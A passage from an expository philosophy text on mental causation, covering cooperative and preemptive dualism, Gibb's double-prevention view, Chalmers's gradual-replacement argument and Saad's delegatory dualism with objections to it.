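*Recent Work on Mental Causation* points out that it is hard to see what evidence could exclude this model, since it would leave no gap in the chain of neural events. But the coincidence that Lowe wants to explain may not exist. When someone types a letter, millions of events in a computer's circuits converge to make it appear on the screen, because they share a cause, the pressing of the key, and because engineers designed the circuits that way. The branches in a brain share causes too, and evolution and learning can explain how they are connected.

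Saad draws from the two proposals a theory he calls cooperative dualism, which does not rely on coincidences. The laws of nature guarantee that the wince follows the brain state, but only the brain state and the pain together cause the wince. The pain therefore has a physical effect, the wince has no separate sufficient physical cause, and nothing anyone can observe conflicts with physics.

The difficulty is to explain why the contributions of the pain and the brain state add up to what physics predicts. Suppose physics predicts that a muscle in the cheek will pull with a force of 5 newtons. If the pain supplies 2 newtons, the brain state must supply exactly 3, although by the ordinary laws of physics it should have supplied all 5. If the total were not 5, physiologists could in principle detect the difference. Won and Lowe propose no psychophysical laws that would make the two amounts add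 up correctly.

### Preemption

On preemptive dualism, Saad's other theory of this kind, the pain is sufficient for the wince and prevents the brain state from causing the wince except through the pain. The brain state is like a sergeant whose order would have made the soldiers advance if a major had not given the same order. The pain therefore has no shortfall to make up. But it must still have exactly the effect that the brain state would have had, and preemptive dualism alone does not explain why it does.

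Cooperative dualism implies that if a miracle removed the pain but left the brain state in place, there would be no wince. Preemptive dualism implies that the brain state would then cause the wince itself, just as the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant. Since the wince does not depend on the pain in that case, a preemptive dualist cannot accept the simple theory that an effect always depends on its cause.

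### Mental events that remove obstacles

Gibb (2015), in *Defending Dualism*, accepts that every physical event with a cause has a complete and immediate physical cause, and that there is no systematic overdetermination. She gives up Efficacy instead. She thinks mental events never cause physical events and are causally relevant to what bodies do only because they remove obstacles, like the button press that let the rock reach the vase. Philosophers call this double prevention, because one event prevents another from preventing a third.

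In Gibb's example, Fred has pins and needles and wants to move his arm, but he also wants to keep still. One neuron in his brain fires and causes a second to fire, which is about to make the arm move. His desire to keep still would have stopped the second neuron from moving the arm, but his stronger desire to move prevents it from doing so, and the arm moves. The physical chain leading to the movement is unbroken, because the desire to move acts only on another non-physical desire.

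Gibb does not count removing an obstacle as causing, because she thinks causation is the exercise of powers, and a missing obstacle has none. *The Causal Closure Principle* acknowledges that removing an obstacle does count if causation is dependence. Fred's desire to move would then be a non-physical cause of his arm's movement, and the exclusion problem would return.

Giving up Efficacy in this way is a smaller concession than accepting epiphenomenalism. Kroedel points out that a nerve also makes a muscle contract by removing an obstruction. If the brain itself only enables the arm to move, saying the same of a desire does little to diminish its role.

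The desire to keep still raises a more serious difficulty. If it could stop a firing neuron from moving an arm, it seems to have the sort of influence over the body that Gibb wants to avoid. She replies that this never happens, because whatever makes the second neuron fire also produces the desire to move. But then the desire to keep still never stops anything. When Fred keeps still, it is because the second neuron did not fire, and his desire to keep still seems to have contributed nothing.

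*Emergent mental properties are not just double-preventers* defends Gibb against two objections but accepts a third, that sometimes there is nothing for a mental event to prevent. Someone who wants to wave to a friend may have no contrary desire. The desire to wave is then either irrelevant to the waving or relevant in some other way, in which case the exclusion problem arises again. The paper proposes giving mental properties a larger role in structuring what causes what.

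The table shows how the three approaches differ.

| Approach | What causes the movement? | What if the physical events occurred without the mental one? | Claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative dualism | The brain state and the experience together | No movement | Closure |
| Preemptive dualism | The experience, with the brain state acting only through it | The same movement, caused by the brain state | Closure |
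| Double prevention | Neural events alone | An obstacle would block the movement, though Gibb thinks this never happens | Efficacy |

### Simple laws and functional duplicates

Cooperative and preemptive dualism both leave open which brain states come with which experiences. Saad therefore turns Chalmers's hope for a short set of psychophysical laws into a constraint, which he calls Upward Systematicity. The laws must yield the experiences in our world from its physical states, and a long list pairing each kind of brain state with an experience would not be enough.

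Dualists face this demand because a true and complete dualist theory would presumably meet it. If they cannot produce even a toy theory that does, we have some reason to doubt that any dualist theory is true. A similar demand applies to the laws that fix what experiences cause. Saad answers it with his recipe on which experiences cause whatever maximises some quantity, such as rationality. He does not build any particular version into his theory because he sees no strong reason to prefer one.

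His last constraint, also from Chalmers, is Organizational Invariance, the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kinds of experience under our laws of nature. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts respond to inputs and to one another, whatever the parts are made of. The principle allows zombies in worlds with other laws, so dualists can accept it without giving up the zombie argument.

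Chalmers supports the principle with an argument about gradual replacement, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a woman's silicon duplicate, with the same functional organisation, could have very different experiences from hers, or none.
2. Surgeons could then turn her into such a system by replacing her neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to every input just as the old neuron did.
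3. Her experiences would change greatly along the way. The red of a tomato might become blue, or fade to nothing.
4. Her functional organisation would stay the same throughout, so she would not notice or report any change. She would not notice even if a switch moved her back and forth between two stages, making her experiences "dance".
5. But a person whose mind is working well, and who is paying attention, notices such large changes in her experience.
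6. So the supposition in line 1 is very probably false.

Line 4 assumes that noticing is a matter of functional organisation. A dualist could say that noticing is partly an experience, and that the woman would silently notice the tomato turning blue while insisting that nothing had changed. This is possible, but almost as strange as her failing to notice. Chalmers does not claim to have ruled out every such possibility. He thinks the idea that our experiences might be changing unnoticed, like the idea that the world began five minutes ago, is coherent but not plausible.

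Some interactionists would object to line 2 instead. If pain changes how neurons fire, a chip that did not help to produce pain might fail to behave like the neuron it replaced. The surgeons could not then remove the pain while keeping the organisation constant. Organizational Invariance would still hold, because systems with different experiences would also differ in organisation. Saad allows for theories that satisfy the principle in this way, but he looks for one that satisfies it through the law linking physical states to experiences.

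### Delegatory dualism

Subset dualism, on which a brain state brings with it any experience whose effects are among its own, already meets both of the new demands, but it overdetermines everything that experiences cause. Saad changes its law slightly and adds a second one. He calls the result delegatory dualism, because physical states "delegate" some of their causal work to experiences. The laws are as follows:

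**Subset Law\*:** Anything that has a physical property *P* also has every experiential property whose causal profile is a subset of *P*'s default causal profile.

**Delegatory Law:** Whenever a subject has an experiential property and a physical property related in this way, the experiential property's causal profile preempts the matching part of the physical property's default profile.

A physical property's default causal profile is the set of effects it would be disposed to produce if no experience interfered. We can work it out by applying the physical laws and ignoring any laws about what experiences cause. Similarly, a sergeant has the power to move the troops by default, because his order is effective as long as no senior officer gives one.

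Suppose that the default profile of C-fibre firing is {wincing, withdrawal, heat}, and that the causal profile of pain is {wincing, withdrawal}. By Subset Law\*, anyone whose C-fibres are firing is then in pain, and the Delegatory Law transfers wincing and withdrawal to the pain:

| Effect | Would C-fibre firing cause it by default? | Is it in pain's profile? | What actually causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
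| Wincing | Yes | Yes | The pain |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | The pain |
| Heat | Yes | No | The C-fibre firing |

If we count the wince and the warming of the tissue as one complex event, the pain and the C-fibre firing cause it jointly. On subset dualism, the first two entries in the last column would instead be "both".

The law refers to default profiles in order to avoid a circle. Suppose it instead required pain's profile to be a subset of the effects that C-fibre firing actually has. If the law produced a pain, the pain would take over wincing and withdrawal, and C-fibre firing would cause only heat. Pain's profile would then no longer be a subset of the firing's effects, so the law would not produce the pain. But without the pain, C-fibre firing would cause wincing and withdrawal, so the law would produce the pain again. Default profiles avoid this circle because they stay the same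 whether or not there is a pain.

The theory explains why pain has the same effects as the brain state it accompanies, which preemptive dualism left unexplained. It also applies to silicon duplicates. If a set of chips has the default profile {wincing, withdrawal, faint radio hum}, pain's profile is a subset of that profile too, so the duplicate is in pain. The by-products of chips and nerve fibres can differ without changing this result, as long as none of them belongs to pain's profile.

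But the example leaves out the steps between the C-fibres and the face. Suppose C-fibre firing causes a second group of neurons to fire, which leads to the wince through further physical events. If the pain takes over as the cause of the wince alone, C-fibre firing still starts an unbroken physical chain that ends in the wince, so the wince again has two sufficient causes. The pain must therefore take over as the cause of the first step, the firing of the second group.

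This means pain's profile has to contain effects inside the brain, not just the behaviour that people associate with pain. If the profile mentioned neurons, a silicon duplicate could not feel pain, because it has no neurons for pain to act on. A delegatory dualist would have to describe the effects in functional terms, such as activating the next component in a certain pattern. That seems possible, but such a profile is much more complicated than {wincing, withdrawal} and much less like what people believe about pain.

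Saad argues for the theory by elimination:

1. Dualism is true, and experiences generally cause physical events. So epiphenomenalism is false.
2. There are no observable violations of Closure. So forms of interactionism that predict them, such as the ampliative and quantum versions, are false.
3. Subset dualism and delegatory dualism are the only remaining available theories that satisfy Upward Systematicity and Organizational Invariance.
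4. The effects of experiences do not generally have a separate, concurrent physical cause as well. So subset dualism is false.
5. So we should accept delegatory dualism.

Line 3 rests on Saad's search of the literature, so a new theory could undermine it. It is also doubtful whether Subset Law\* is as systematic as it looks. The law is short, but it yields a pain from C-fibre firing only if we already know that {wincing, withdrawal} is the profile of pain and not of pleasure or the taste of mint. If nothing explains why each experience has its profile, the theory still needs the long list that Upward Systematicity was meant to exclude, but as a list of profiles instead of laws. Saad leaves open how experiences get their profiles, and says that some versions of the theory could derive them from a law like the one about rationality. Only those versions clearly satisfy Upward Systematicity.

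### Do the two laws hide the violations on purpose?

A kettle behaves as physics predicts because physical laws govern it and no experience interferes. On delegatory dualism, a conscious brain also behaves as physics predicts, but partly because psychophysical laws supply experiences that do some of the causing. This match is suspicious, because we would not expect two different sets of laws to produce the same apparent conformity to physics if they were independent.

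Saad compares this worry with one about Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics on which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their movements. Reconciling the theory with relativity seems to require a fact about which distant events are simultaneous that no experiment could reveal. Critics call this conspiratorial, because they expect a determined observer to be able to discover the basic structure of the world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that nobody adjusted the theory to hide anything, and that the simplest equations happen to imply that experiments cannot reveal the extra structure.

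Similarly, Saad says that the unobservability of Closure violations is a consequence of Subset Law\*, not an ad hoc addition to delegatory dualism. He introduced Subset Law\* to meet the demands for simple laws and for sameness of experience in duplicates. This is a good defence of that law, but Subset Law\* does not by itself produce any violations. They arise from the Delegatory Law, which changes what causes a wince without changing anything observable. Maudlin's defence does not cover a law of that sort, because the equations of Bohmian mechanics predict the results of experiments, whereas deleting the Delegatory Law would change no predictions.

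Critics may therefore call the Delegatory Law ad hoc. Saad asks what they mean:

- They may mean that the law has no motivation. He replies that it helps to produce a simple theory that satisfies all five constraints.
- They may mean that the theory makes no testable predictions. He replies that an observed violation of Closure would refute it.
- They may mean that it makes the same predictions as subset dualism. He agrees, but points out that epiphenomenalism, overdeterminist dualism and physicalism also make the same predictions as one another.

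The second reply is weak because an observed violation would refute the assumption that brains by default behave as physics predicts, and the Delegatory Law has nothing to do with that assumption. The first and third replies are better, but they make the case for the law depend entirely on how bad overdetermination is. Someone who does not object to a wince having two sufficient causes has no reason to believe the law.

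Another objection is that the theory requires experiences to act on laws. C-fibre firing would cause a wince by physical law, but a pain prevents it from causing the wince, seemingly by overriding the law. Saad replies that many laws apply only in some circumstances. Under Newton's first law, for example, an object keeps moving at a constant velocity if no outside force acts on it. A player who hits a puck acts on the puck, not on Newton's law, and the law does not cover what happens next. A pain could likewise be a circumstance in which physical laws do not give C-fibre firing its usual powers. This is enough to answer the charge that the theory makes no sense, although the pain, unlike the player's action, changes nothing that we could see.

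### Does preemption inherit the faults of overdetermination?

Saad regards this as the most pressing objection to his theory. When he published the theory in February 2025, he was still working on a companion paper that would answer the objection in full. He argues that preemption avoids two of the faults that critics find in overdetermination. The first is coincidence, which Subset Law\* removes just as the original law does in subset dualism. The second is a failure of additivity, which does not arise in preemption. If one rock breaks a window before a second arrives, nobody expects the second rock to have added to the force of the impact.

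The comparison with the rocks raises the question of what makes it true that the pain preempts the brain state. The window is already broken when the second rock arrives, but nothing in the brain interrupts the process that leads from the C-fibres to the wince. Electrical and chemical signals pass from the C-fibres to the next neurons, and those neurons fire, just as they would if there were no pain.

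The major and the sergeant are a better comparison, since the soldiers hear both orders. The major has priority because the soldiers would have obeyed the major if he had given a different order, but would not have obeyed the sergeant if he had. Suppose that a miracle replaced the pain with an itch while the C-fibres kept firing. The itch's profile, {scratching}, is not a subset of the default profile of C-fibre firing, so the Delegatory Law would not apply and C-fibre firing would itself cause the wince. Suppose instead that the pain stayed but the C-fibre firing were replaced by a brain state that by default causes laughter. The pain would presumably still cause the wince.

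So the wince would still occur if either the pain or the brain state alone were different, just as a prisoner shot by two marksmen would still have died if either one had held his fire. By this test, the pain and the brain state look like sufficient causes of equal standing. The pain has priority only because a law gives it priority.

A delegatory dualist can accept this and say that causal facts are basic. Two worlds could then match in everything that happens and everything that would have happened, yet differ in what causes what. Philosophers who think that causation consists in some pattern of dependence will say that the Delegatory Law describes no real difference, and that delegatory dualism is the same view as subset dualism. Saad can therefore avoid overdetermination only if a fairly demanding view of causation is true. An epiphenomenalist who holds the same view of causation can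 add a law that the brain state always preempts the pain, and no observation could favour either law over the other.

### Too few experiences or too many

Schmid's question of why there are any experiences also arises for Subset Law\*, since the physical world might have contained nothing with the right default profile. Saad suggests that there could be a large and varied collection of experiential properties, most of which are never instantiated. The larger the collection, the less surprising it is that some of them match something physical. He adds that every theory faces a similar question because, on any view, only a small fraction of possible physical states are enough for experience.

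A large collection creates the opposite problem. The set {wincing, withdrawal, heat} has seven non-empty subsets. If each were the profile of some experience, anyone whose C-fibres fired would have seven experiences at once. One of them would have the profile {heat}, so even the warming of the tissue would be caused by an experience, and C-fibre firing would cause none of the three effects directly. A brain state with 20 default effects would come with more than a million experiences. Simple objects would have experiences too. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, so it would have any experience whose only effect was to turn on the heating.

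Four of the seven subsets contain wincing, so four of these experiences would each be sufficient for the same wince. The Delegatory Law settles priority between an experience and a physical state, but not between two experiences. Non-Overdetermination, as Saad states it, does not forbid an effect from having several sufficient experiences, because it concerns only effects that have both a non-physical and a physical cause. But anyone who dislikes the idea that a pain and a brain state are each sufficient for a wince should dislike this too. The problem could arise even with only a few experiences. A person who touches a hot stove may feel both pain and fear, and if each is disposed to make the hand pull away, the movement has two sufficient causes.

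A delegatory dualist can reduce the number of experiences by holding that only certain complicated profiles belong to experiences. Thermostats would then feel nothing, and a person would have only a few experiences at a time. But excluding more profiles weakens Saad's explanation of why brains happen to match any of those that remain. An independent reason to think that experiences have complicated profiles would help, and a law that fixed the profiles might provide one. The toy law about rationality, for example, might give profiles only to experiences that can provide reasons for action. Until someone works out such a law in detail, nobody can use delegatory dualism to calculate how many experiences a person with a stubbed toe is having.
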